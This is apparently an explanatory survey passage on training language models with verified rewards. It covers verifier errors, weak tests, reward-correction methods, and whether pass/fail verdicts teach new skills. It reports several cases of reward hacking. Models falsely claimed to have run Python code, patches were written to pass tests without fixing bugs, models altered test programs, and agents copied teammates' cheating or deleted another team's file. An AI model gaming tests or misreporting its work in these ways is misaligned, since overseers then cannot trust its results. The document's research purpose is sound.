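Random errors depend only on whether the response is correct. Systematic errors depend on something in the problem or the response, such as a format or a word, so a policy can learn to produce or avoid them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to a perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct after 500 training steps.

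| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong responses | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random half of correct responses | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct responses that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
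| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2%, so the "python" rule destroyed nearly all their initial ability, even though few wrong responses contained the word at first. The models learned to write Python-like code, falsely claim to have run it and report an arbitrary number as the output, rather than just add the word to an otherwise normal solution. "Certainly" was less harmful because a model can open with it and then do the arithmetic properly. Accuracy stopped rising once nearly every response contained the word, since every attempt then passed and the groups gave no gradient.

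*J* can't predict the collapse. The "python" rule never fails a correct response, so TPR stays at 1 and *J* can't be negative. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts pretend to run code and are all wrong, while the other 90 reason step by step and 20 of them are right. The rule passes the 10 fakes and the 20 correct answers. Since 10 of the 80 wrong answers pass, the false positive rate is 12.5% and *J* is 0.875, close to its maximum of 1. But pretending to run code passes every time, while step-by-step reasoning passes only 22% of the time. The policy can control its approach but not whether its answer is correct, so the verdicts favour pretending to run code even though it produced no correct answers.

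This error destroys less Shannon information than random false positives at the same 12.5% rate. A learner given the rule could ignore the verdicts on the 10 fakes and trust the other 90, which would supply an average of 0.69 bits per attempt, compared with 0.45 bits under random false positives. The systematic error still does more harm in training because the policy gradient does not filter out the wrong verdicts.

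Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with dozens of three-word phrases, training one model for each. The outcome depended largely on how often the phrase appeared before training and on what they call its conditional advantage. This is the average advantage, under the perfect verifier, of responses containing the phrase, and it is positive if those responses tend to be better than average.

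Rewarding a common phrase with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, "reason step by" comes from the prompt and appeared in 12.8% of initial responses. Rewarding it taught the model to repeat the prompt endlessly, and accuracy fell to 2%. "Let me verify" had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of initial responses. It disappeared during training, and accuracy reached 89%. When the rewarded phrase had a positive conditional advantage, accuracy plateaued, at 68% for "to the result".

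The harm a verifier error does therefore depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so the "python" rule had no effect on it. But it already produced many nearly right answers, and its accuracy collapsed when those were rewarded, whereas the base models' accuracy had only levelled off. When the "python" rule worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it, probably because a wrong answer then received half the average reward of a right one.

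Lowering the verifier's error rate can even reduce the model's final accuracy. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it passed fewer wrong responses than before, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors teach the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Systematic false negatives are usually less harmful, because a model can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every response in English, so at first almost nothing passed and *J* was close to zero. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector by inserting repetitive English words. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than they would have with a perfect verifier.

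Verifiers in ordinary use have weaknesses similar to the errors planted in the arithmetic setting. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with a language model as the verifier in which 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to the opening words "Thought Process:", which the verifier wrongly accepted. Plesner and colleagues replaced their tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller verifier, the policy's score later fell to 65.2% while the scores the verifier gave it kept rising. Both verifiers passed more than 90% of correct responses, so false positives are a likelier cause of the smaller one's worse result than false negatives, although each result comes from a single run.

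Wrong answer keys cause a different kind of systematic error, one specific to each problem. If the stored answer is a common mistake, correct responses always fail and that mistake passes, so *J* is negative for that problem. Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang replaced stored answers with the model's own wrong ones. The survey gives the average loss on five mathematics tests as 1.5 points with 10% of answers replaced and 9.8 points with all replaced. These losses are much smaller than the collapse expected from a negative *J*, perhaps because training on a wrong answer still teaches general habits that help on new problems.

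*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports a similar test that used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the new key. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost every training answer was corrupted. Llama models earned high training rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the specific wrong answers.

### Correcting for known error rates

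If a developer knows the error rates and the errors are random, a simple formula removes the bias from the reward. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each verdict *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FPR}}{J}$$

With an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.8, a pass counts as 1.29 and a fail as −0.14. On average, these values give the same rewards as a perfect verifier. A correct response passes 80% of the time, so its average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A wrong response passes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0.

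In GRPO, the correction cancels out because subtracting the mean removes any constant added to the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would have been without verifier errors. On GSM8K with 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, Qwen3-0.6B scored 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with corrected rewards alone and 77.9% with both changes. It scored 78.4% with a perfect verifier.

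The corrected rewards carry no more information than the verdicts, because computing on the verdicts can't add any. If an algorithm only subtracts the mean and one pair of error rates applies to every problem, the correction just multiplies the reward's part of every update by 1/*J*. That strengthens the reward relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model, but the scatter grows by the same factor. At *J* = 0.7, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0% on GSM8K, well above the 65.7% it reached with a perfect verifier. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but a stronger update would explain the result more simply.

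The error rates have to be measured in practice, so El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training problems, altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones, and counted the verifier's mistakes. They estimated 2% false positives and 39% false negatives for AceMath-7B-RM, a learned verifier. Correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's score from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, where the verifier wrongly passed 53% of altered programs, the gains were at most 1.5 points. The error-rate estimates would be inaccurate if the policy's own mistakes were harder for the verifier to detect than the artificial ones.

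Cai and colleagues propose two corrections. The backward correction resembles the formula above, needs both error rates and becomes noisier as *J* shrinks. The forward correction needs only the false negative rate, which they estimate during training by sending about 10% of the rule-based checker's rejections to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2% when false negatives depended on format, but by only 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers. The forward correction failed when Zhu and Kang tried it on answer keys made from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

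A second verifier can add information that a correction can't. TinyV uses a model with 1.5 billion parameters to recheck each answer that the rule-based checker rejects. The survey reports that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower. The method concentrates the extra checking on rejections, where answer checkers make most of their mistakes. It can also introduce new false positives, and its developers did not report how many.

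Occasional access to a perfect verifier also helps. When Egashira and colleagues used one on every tenth step, the runs that had levelled off under "Certainly" or near-miss errors came close to normal accuracy. Preventing the collapse under "python" took a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed every response, so only the steps with the perfect verifier contributed to learning.

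## What happens when weak tests accept wrong programs

In the programming exercise, one of the eight attempts passed all three tests although it was wrong. In Python it looks like this:

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    first = second = -1000
    for n in numbers:
        if n > first:
            first, second = n, first
        elif second < n < first:
            second = n
    return second
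```

The function returns 2 for [3, 1, 2], 4 for [7, 7, 4] and −5 for [−5, −2, −9], as the tests require. It fails only when the second-largest number is below −1000, and none of the tests uses such a list.

The three tests are fixed and the program is deterministic, so it will pass every time, whichever model writes it. Random errors average out over many attempts if the verifier passes correct programs more often than wrong ones, but here this program and a correct one both earn exactly 1 on every attempt. Rerunning the tests on the same program adds zero bits because the second verdict is fully predictable.

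### Why line coverage is a poor guide

Programmers often judge a test suite by its line coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Here the first test alone runs every line, and the three together make each condition come out both true and false. The tests still miss the bug, even though all three run the faulty line, which sets the two starting values.

To catch a bug, a test has to run the faulty code on an input where the fault changes the result, and compare that result with the right answer. Coverage measures only whether the code ran, so a test suite with 100% coverage would keep it even if someone deleted all the expected answers. Coverage also can't reveal a missing case, because the program has no code for that case.

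The chance of catching the bug depends on the inputs. Tests that use numbers between −100 and 100 will never catch it, even if there are a million of them. If each test instead uses three whole numbers drawn at random between −10,000 and 10,000, one test catches it about 43% of the time and three tests about 81%. In general, if a wrong program fails on a share *d* of the inputs from which the tests come, it survives *n* independent tests with probability

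$$(1-d)^n$$

A bug that shows up on 1% of inputs survives three tests 97% of the time and 105 tests 35% of the time.

### How often tests accept wrong programs

EvalPlus, a 2023 project by Jiawei Liu and colleagues, measured the problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks that developers used to compare models. The project gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests. Gupta and Joshi report that the added tests lowered models' pass@k scores by up to 19.3–28.9%, and that about 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

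Tests for larger programs have the same problem. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model writes a patch, and tests from the project check it. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the project's own fix on further inputs, and counted a task as hackable if the two behaved differently.

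| Model that wrote the patches | Hackable tasks | Hackable on a case the bug report describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, without seeing the real fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The first version of the audit, from June 2026, reported a rate of 28.6%, and other papers still quote roughly that figure. The November revision lowered the rate to 22.4% because, on three of the 14 tasks originally counted, the only "wrong" patches that passed were copies of the correct fix. On R2E-Gym, a collection built for training, the tests accepted wrong patches on 2 to 4 of 16 tasks.

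The rate depends on the attacker as well as the tests. The last row is closest to reinforcement learning because its attacker, like a model in training, didn't see the fix, while the other attackers saw its first 30 lines. The right-hand column is more reliable, because a patch can differ from the project's fix on some unrelated input and still be a valid repair. The sample is small, with 49 tasks from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

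These attackers were trying to fool the tests, which a model in training may not do, so Rajan also examined patches that had already served as training data. SWE-smith released 5,016 coding sessions that were used to fine-tune a model. Each was kept because its patch passed the tests, as in expert iteration. Rajan ran 873 patches that differed in wording from the correct fix, and 19.4% of them gave a different result on a case that the bug report describes. Many of these differences were harmless, such as formatting changes. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes, and a second model's review put the range at 6.4–10.5%. One wrong fix loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have loaded. The rate of patches judged wrong was 5.4% for R2E-Gym's training sessions and 2.3% for a sample from NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, but no person checked any of these labels.

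Language models are not yet reliable at writing the missing tests. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the wrong patches on SWE-bench tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the correct patch. One of them asserted the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Adding such a test can do more harm than the gap it was meant to close, because every correct patch then fails and only wrong patches can earn reward. A model that reviewed the new tests without running them missed many of these defects. It classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

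Several organisations have since repaired or abandoned these benchmarks. Rajan reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after finding that the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks rejected correct solutions. In July, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro were also broken. The team behind SWE-bench Pro V2 then spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks in the new version and still found wrong patches that passed the tests on 23 of them. The Arctic-SWE project has strengthened R2E-Gym's tests and reports better training results.

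It is unclear how often current models submit wrong patches that pass the tests. On DeepSWE, a 2026 benchmark, Rajan found that 12 of 1,344 passing patches (0.9%) were wrong. TestJack, another audit, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on the same benchmark. The two audits used different models and attempts. Rajan's figure is also a lower bound, because a patch counted as wrong only if it failed to meet a stated requirement and was marked wrong in all three model reviews. Even so, the gap is too large to leave much confidence in either figure.

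### Training on weak and strong tests

In July 2026, Zhang ran an experiment to measure how weak tests affect a model that trains on them, which an audit can't show (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026). Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the main predictions and analysis in writing before seeing the results.

The tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. EvalPlus had generated about 105 extra tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, using groups of eight attempts. Five runs used the original tests as the reward, and five used only the extra tests. The problems, random seeds and computation were the same. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both sets of models on 292 new problems.

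During training, the runs with the original tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward than the runs with the extra tests. On the new problems, the models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 points higher, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The weak tests inflated the training score but did little or no measurable harm to the model. This agrees with the prediction from *J*, which is positive for these tests.

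Zhang decided in advance to count a gap below 1.5 points as harmless, and the result is comfortably inside that margin. But training raised scores on new problems by only about 2 points on average, so a loss of 0.74 points, which is still within the interval, would be about a third of the gain.

Zhang next examined all 2,821 false positives, programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. Only 47.57% contained real bugs, with a 95% interval of 36.4–60.5%. The interval is wide because the false positives cluster in certain problems. Most of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests, unclear problem statements or time limits. One problem asks for the length of the longest run of capital letters. EvalPlus had computed the expected answers with a faulty reference program, so the expected answer is wrong in 48 of that problem's 102 extra tests. For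 "Aaa", it is 0 when it should be 1.

The shares for two other models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, were 45.37% and 62.78%. The Llama figure has been checked the least and may be too high, since Qwen's share began at 68.84% and fell with each round of checking.

### Whether training taught the wrong programs

If training teaches a model to exploit gaps in the tests, false positives should make up a growing share of its passes. In Zhang's runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang also trained the other two models for 800 steps and found no growth. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a modest rise, but the Llama runs would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

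Zhang concludes that training selected errors the models already made and did not teach them new ones. Zhang looked at 11 problems on which the same wrong output kept earning rewards, and sampled fresh programs from the untrained models. On nine of them, that output was at least as common among the untrained models' false positives as it was after training. The trained models also hadn't settled on one wrong program. On the problem with the most persistent false positives, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different.

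GRPO's credit assignment helps to explain this. When a group contains both a correct program and a wrong one that passes, both get the same advantage, so the update favours neither. The reward goes entirely to wrong programs only when every pass in the group is a false positive, which happened in 11.9% of Qwen's groups with at least one pass. Those updates push the model towards mistakes. But the mistakes differ from problem to problem, so even though they don't average out over attempts at one problem, they may average out over many and have little combined effect on how the model writes other programs.

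On the 47 held-out problems whose original tests let wrong programs through, Qwen did 1.60 points worse after training on the original tests than after training on the extra ones. This could mean that weak tests do harm on problems of this kind. But the DeepSeek model did 1.39 points better, so the effect may not be real.

The experiment used models with 1–1.5 billion parameters, short problems and a few hundred training steps. The results could differ on larger tasks. Zhang cites a study of coding agents in which the gap between passing the tests and meeting the specification widened by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size.

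The extra tests also replaced the original ones instead of adding to them, and for 313 of MBPP's 378 problems the two suites have no test in common. About 1.4% of the programs rewarded for passing the extra tests would have failed the original ones. The experiment therefore compares a small flawed suite with a much larger one that is also flawed. When Zhang rescored the other two models' answers on both suites combined, the overall conclusion did not change.

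### Accidental passes and deliberate cheating

The wrong programs in Zhang's experiment were ordinary attempts with bugs. A model can also try to pass the tests without solving the task, by fitting its code to the tests it can see or interfering with how they are scored. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is more dangerous in training than ordinary bugs because the same approach can pass on many different tasks, so the updates reinforce each other. The trigger words in the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues worked the same way.

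Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could alter the test program. With reinforcement learning alone, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true accuracy stopped improving. The researchers also fine-tuned six models before reinforcement learning, using worked examples of which 1.2% contained cheating. Two of these models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true accuracy collapsed. At the peak, 80–90% of attempts were cheating, compared with Zhang's flat 15%.

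Finished models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

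These rates also include behavior other than passing tests dishonestly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using. The rates therefore can't be compared directly with the share of wrong patches that pass the tests.

The situation also affects how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested six leading models working as teams of agents. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate cheat successfully, 94% did the same.

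### The ceiling on resampling

False positives also limit what a developer can gain by running a finished model again and again until an attempt passes. Suppose each attempt at a problem is correct with probability *p* and passes with probability *q*. The first pass may come on the first attempt, or on the second after one fail, and so on. The probability that it is correct is

$$p\cdot\text{TPR}\,\big[1 + (1-q) + (1-q)^2 + \cdots\big] = \frac{p\cdot\text{TPR}}{q}$$

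where TPR is the share of correct programs that pass. This is simply the share of passes that are correct, and no number of attempts can raise it. In the earlier examples of a noisy verifier, where the model was right 20% and 1% of the time, the ceilings are 71% and 17%. A perfect verifier would raise both to 100%.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, using the original tests to decide which programs passed and the EvalPlus tests to decide which were correct. A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong, so some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, even with unlimited attempts.

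Resampling looks even worse when accepting a wrong program does harm. If a correct program is worth 1 and a wrong one that passes does harm *c*, accepting a pass is worthwhile only if the share of passes that are correct exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% when the harm equals the benefit and 80% when the harm is four times as large. A model usually solves the easy problems in its first few attempts, so later passes come from harder problems and are more often wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit on attempts was often below 10, even if computation were free. For weak models it could be zero, because a pass was more likely to do harm than good.

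### Repairing the tests

More tests help only if their inputs expose different bugs and their expected answers are right. EvalPlus's tests removed the 8.37 points of inflated reward, but about half of the apparent false positives they exposed in Zhang's experiment were not real bugs. Training with these tests barely improved the model, and the main benefit at this scale was a training score that developers could trust more.

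In adversarial testing, someone takes a wrong program that passes and writes a test to block it. Each new test must be run twice, to confirm that the correct program passes and the wrong one fails. Checking only the correct program isn't enough. In Rajan's audit, a model judge approved 42 tests that the correct patch passed, but the wrong patch also passed 16 of them. Using both checks, Rajan later produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in SWE-smith's data. Another system that Rajan cites reduced Claude Opus 5's success rate at attacking Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.9% to 12.1%. Such tests block only the kinds of error that someone has already found, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found many that Claude Sonnet 4 had missed.

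Fuzzing searches for weaknesses by feeding a program many unusual inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applied it to verifiers for mathematics, code and structured commands, comparing a faulty version of each with a stricter one. The weakest code verifier accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs because it counted printed text as an answer. Checking the function's return value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Ray planted the faults in toy verifiers, so these figures don't show how common such faults are in practice.

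A stricter verifier may also reject valid answers in an unexpected format. Ray warns about this after comparing two existing mathematics checkers. In that small test, however, the stricter checker rejected all ten wrong answers that the other had accepted, and it still accepted all 40 correct answers.

Rajan tried a related method on 40 scientific tasks. It corrupts correct outputs in known ways, such as by shuffling rows or adding noise, and checks whether the grader rejects them. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. Language models told to attack the same tasks had found none of these five weaknesses, so the two methods complement each other.

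A developer can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran them on both test suites. The share of passing programs that failed the extra tests predicted well which problems would produce false positives in training, with a rank correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean the same order. On the 77 training problems this audit flagged, 45.9% of the passes during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of all false positives.

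This kind of audit needs a second, stronger test suite. It also reveals little about problems that the untrained model rarely solves. If only four programs pass and none of them fails the extra tests, the true share of false positives could still be as high as 60%. The audit also can't detect a way of cheating that the model learns only during training. Running the second suite on programs written during training helps with the last two limitations. In Zhang's experiment, this exposed false positives on 74 problems that had passed the first audit.

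## Whether so few bits can teach a model something new

Sceptics about training on verdicts argue roughly as follows:

1. A verdict supplies at most one bit, and almost none when passes are rare.
2. A new ability takes many bits from outside the model.
3. Verdicts can therefore only bring out what the model already does some of the time.

The claim about verdicts is correct but weaker than it looks. The claim about outside bits is true for facts but not for many skills. The conclusion depends on how rare a behaviour can be and still count as something the model already does.

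### How little a verdict supplies

A pass/fail verdict provably carries at most one bit of information, however long the response is. Verdicts carry the least information on hard problems, where the model most needs to improve.

But the one-bit limit applies to each verdict, and a run collects many. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's verdicts could have supplied up to 5.3 million bits, while the 13-parameter adapter that Morris and colleagues trained held 208 bits. Pass rates also change during training. Developers choose problems that the model sometimes solves, and as it improves, harder problems begin to produce both passes and fails. The limit rules out fast learning on problems the model almost never solves, but a long run can still teach it a lot.

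### Whether a new ability has to come from outside

Arbitrary facts are the sceptics' best example. Ten thousand random ten-digit phone numbers hold about 332,000 bits, and a model can't work them out by reasoning. It would need about five billion guesses on average for each number if the only feedback were "right" or "wrong". Much of a language is arbitrary in the same way, since nothing about a dog determines the word for it.

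The method for multiplying two twenty-digit numbers fits on a page, and a pre-trained model has read it many times. If the model still usually gets the product wrong, it has the method but can't carry it out reliably. Training can make that knowledge usable even where the model gains no information in Shannon's sense.

A few bits can also make a large difference when they are used to select among things the model can already do. If it has 1,000 methods for starting a problem and one works far better than the rest, ten bits are enough to identify that method, however complicated it is.

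In July 2026, Beren made a signal-to-noise argument for why the bits from verdicts might be unusually relevant to the task being trained. Predicting the next token trains a model on a huge mixture of tasks, and only a small part of each update concerns any one of them, such as getting algebra problems right. For algebra, the rest of the update is noise. Eventually the noise swamps the remaining signal, and the model stops improving at algebra even though the text still contains useful lessons. Reinforcement learning drops the other tasks from the objective, so the model can learn from the weak signal.

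Beren compares this to cutting the learning rate late in pre-training, which makes the updates less noisy and sharply improves the model's predictions within hundreds or thousands of steps. That improvement spreads thinly over everything the model predicts, while reinforcement learning concentrates it on one kind of task. This would also explain why the resulting abilities are so uneven.

Beren calls the account speculative, and one piece of its evidence is weak. That evidence is the finding that policy gradients beat supervised fine-tuning on the model's own successful attempts, although fine-tuning trains on every token. The model wrote those tokens, so they carry no outside information, and counting bits gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to win. Xiong and colleagues also found that the gap nearly closes when the attempts are fresh.

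A pass/fail verdict is also a noisy signal, because GRPO applies it to every token of the response, including tokens that didn't affect the result. But this misplaced credit cancels out over more samples, whereas a model trained on more example text keeps learning incidental details.

Beren also concedes much to the sceptics, since the argument covers only abilities that are a few bits away from what the model can already do. Developers shorten that distance with mid-training, a late stage of pre-training on text that resembles the target tasks. Mid-training also raises the pass rate enough for verdicts to carry useful information.

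### Gains from random rewards

A rise in accuracy does not measure the information a model received, because accuracy can rise even when a coin toss decides the rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Spurious Rewards*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five different rewards. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
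|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The flawed rewards had much less effect on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model's training data, changing the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points. They also rarely helped Llama or OLMo models.

Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math often writes Python in its solutions without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers did this, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training on the flawed rewards raised the share of answers with Python to about 90%. If both kinds of answer had kept their accuracy, this shift would have added about 8 points, so it accounts for less than half of the gain from coin-toss rewards.

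In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the shift to clipping, GRPO's limit on how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability. Coin-toss rewards push each token up as often as down, so without clipping the pushes cancel on average. *Reasoning or Memorization?* gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 and a limit of 20% either way. Clipping blocks further pushes down once the probability falls below 0.68, but it never blocks pushes up, because the upper limit would be 1.02 and a probability cannot exceed 1. Tokens that are already likely therefore tend to become more likely, whatever the reward.

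*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains mainly to memorised test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen never did so on a newer set of problems. When it trained on freshly generated arithmetic, correct rewards raised its score steadily, random rewards produced small and unstable changes, and reversed rewards ruined its performance. The arithmetic problems had long decimal answers that the model almost never matched exactly, so the correct reward measured closeness on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of giving a pass/fail verdict.

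Memorised problems can't explain everything, because Mao and colleagues found gains from random rewards on synthetic arithmetic. They also proved that such rewards carry no information about correctness. Two training runs with the same random numbers but different answer keys would have the same problems, responses, rewards and updates, because the program never reads the key. Both would produce the same model, so the result can't depend on which answers were right. The proof covers only the training loop, so researchers could still let information in by choosing settings based on scored results.

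The effect of a reward depended on how far OLMo 2's pre-training had progressed. After 34 billion tokens, genuine verdicts added 0.4 points and random rewards added 0.5. By the end of the main stage, at 3.9 trillion tokens, genuine verdicts produced large gains. Random rewards did so only in mid-training, and only for a few of the saved copies. A copy's starting score poorly predicted how high training could raise it. Two copies that started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with genuine verdicts.

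*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) connects the gains to how accurate the model already is, since an accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. Mao and colleagues tested whether this explanation was enough. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, 16 times each, on the same fixed set of responses and random rewards. The checkpoint from the end of the main stage gained 0.6 points on average. The one from early mid-training gained 4.5 points on average, and its best run went from 13.5% to 80%. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from the models.

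The prompts also mattered. In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no score exceeded 23%. Being told what kind of task to attempt evidently helped the model, even with no problem to solve and no useful reward.

Picking out the best run does use the answer key. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of *N* finished models conveys at most log₂ *N* bits about the key. This bound doesn't limit the improvement, because a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. Among 16 runs, selecting the one that gained 66.5 points to reach 80% conveyed at most four bits.

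A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much information a model has received. To find out what the verdicts contributed, a developer needs a comparison run with random rewards. By that comparison, the verdicts account for about 75 of 79.5 points for OLMo 2 at the end of the main stage, but only about 8 of 29 for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500.

Random rewards carry no information about correctness, so gains from them contradict the claim that new ability must come from outside bits. These gains also give the sceptics some support, because the rewards can't have taught the model which answers were right. Mao and colleagues don't conclude that the model had the whole skill from the start, since it can still learn from the prompts and its own responses. Gupta and Joshi consider the cause of the gains unsettled, because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

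### Whether the original model could already solve the problems

The most direct evidence for the sceptics comes from giving the original model many more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved.

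A model is more likely to guess a right answer by luck when it makes many attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model solved 25 problems on which fewer than 5% of its attempts were right. It had written at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

They also measured how well the original model could predict the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, using perplexity, which is low when a model assigns each token a high probability. The trained model's solutions were among the easiest for the original to predict. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 had a higher pass@k than its original at every *k* tested, so text from a stronger teacher did seem to teach the model something new.

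*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers the explanation that, without outside exploration, RLVR mainly reweights responses the model already samples.

The perplexity test can easily miss a new idea because it averages over all the tokens. A single step that the original model would take once in a million attempts raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by only 1.4%. Some of the training was also short, with one programming model getting 832 training steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and leave open whether more training would change it.

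Pass@k can also fall when a model learns to solve new problems but loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH problems. On separate test sets, they tracked the problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. On two harder tests, the last 15 passes raised average single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

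Chen and colleagues trace the losses to problems that the model can already solve. One pass in eight attempts suggests a pass rate of about 1/8, so 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of solutions the model tries. When they updated the model only on groups of attempts that all failed, pushing it away from those answers, pass@256 on the harder tests rose above the original model's.

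This is evidence of new solutions, but not strong evidence. A problem with a pass rate of 0.1% will produce 256 straight failures 77% of the time, so some of the "unsolvable" problems may just have been difficult. The full method also did more to prevent losses than to add abilities. Its pass@256 was within half a point of the original model's on three of four tests. On the fourth, AIME 2025, it was ten points higher, which is three problems out of 30.

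Longer training has extended what models can solve in some areas. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that found this on tasks unlike those in pre-training, where the original model did badly. The robot-sorting puzzles of Sun and colleagues, which a model learned to solve from nothing with the help of partial credit, are one such task. On familiar mathematics and programming, longer training helps less and can reduce the number of problems a model can solve.

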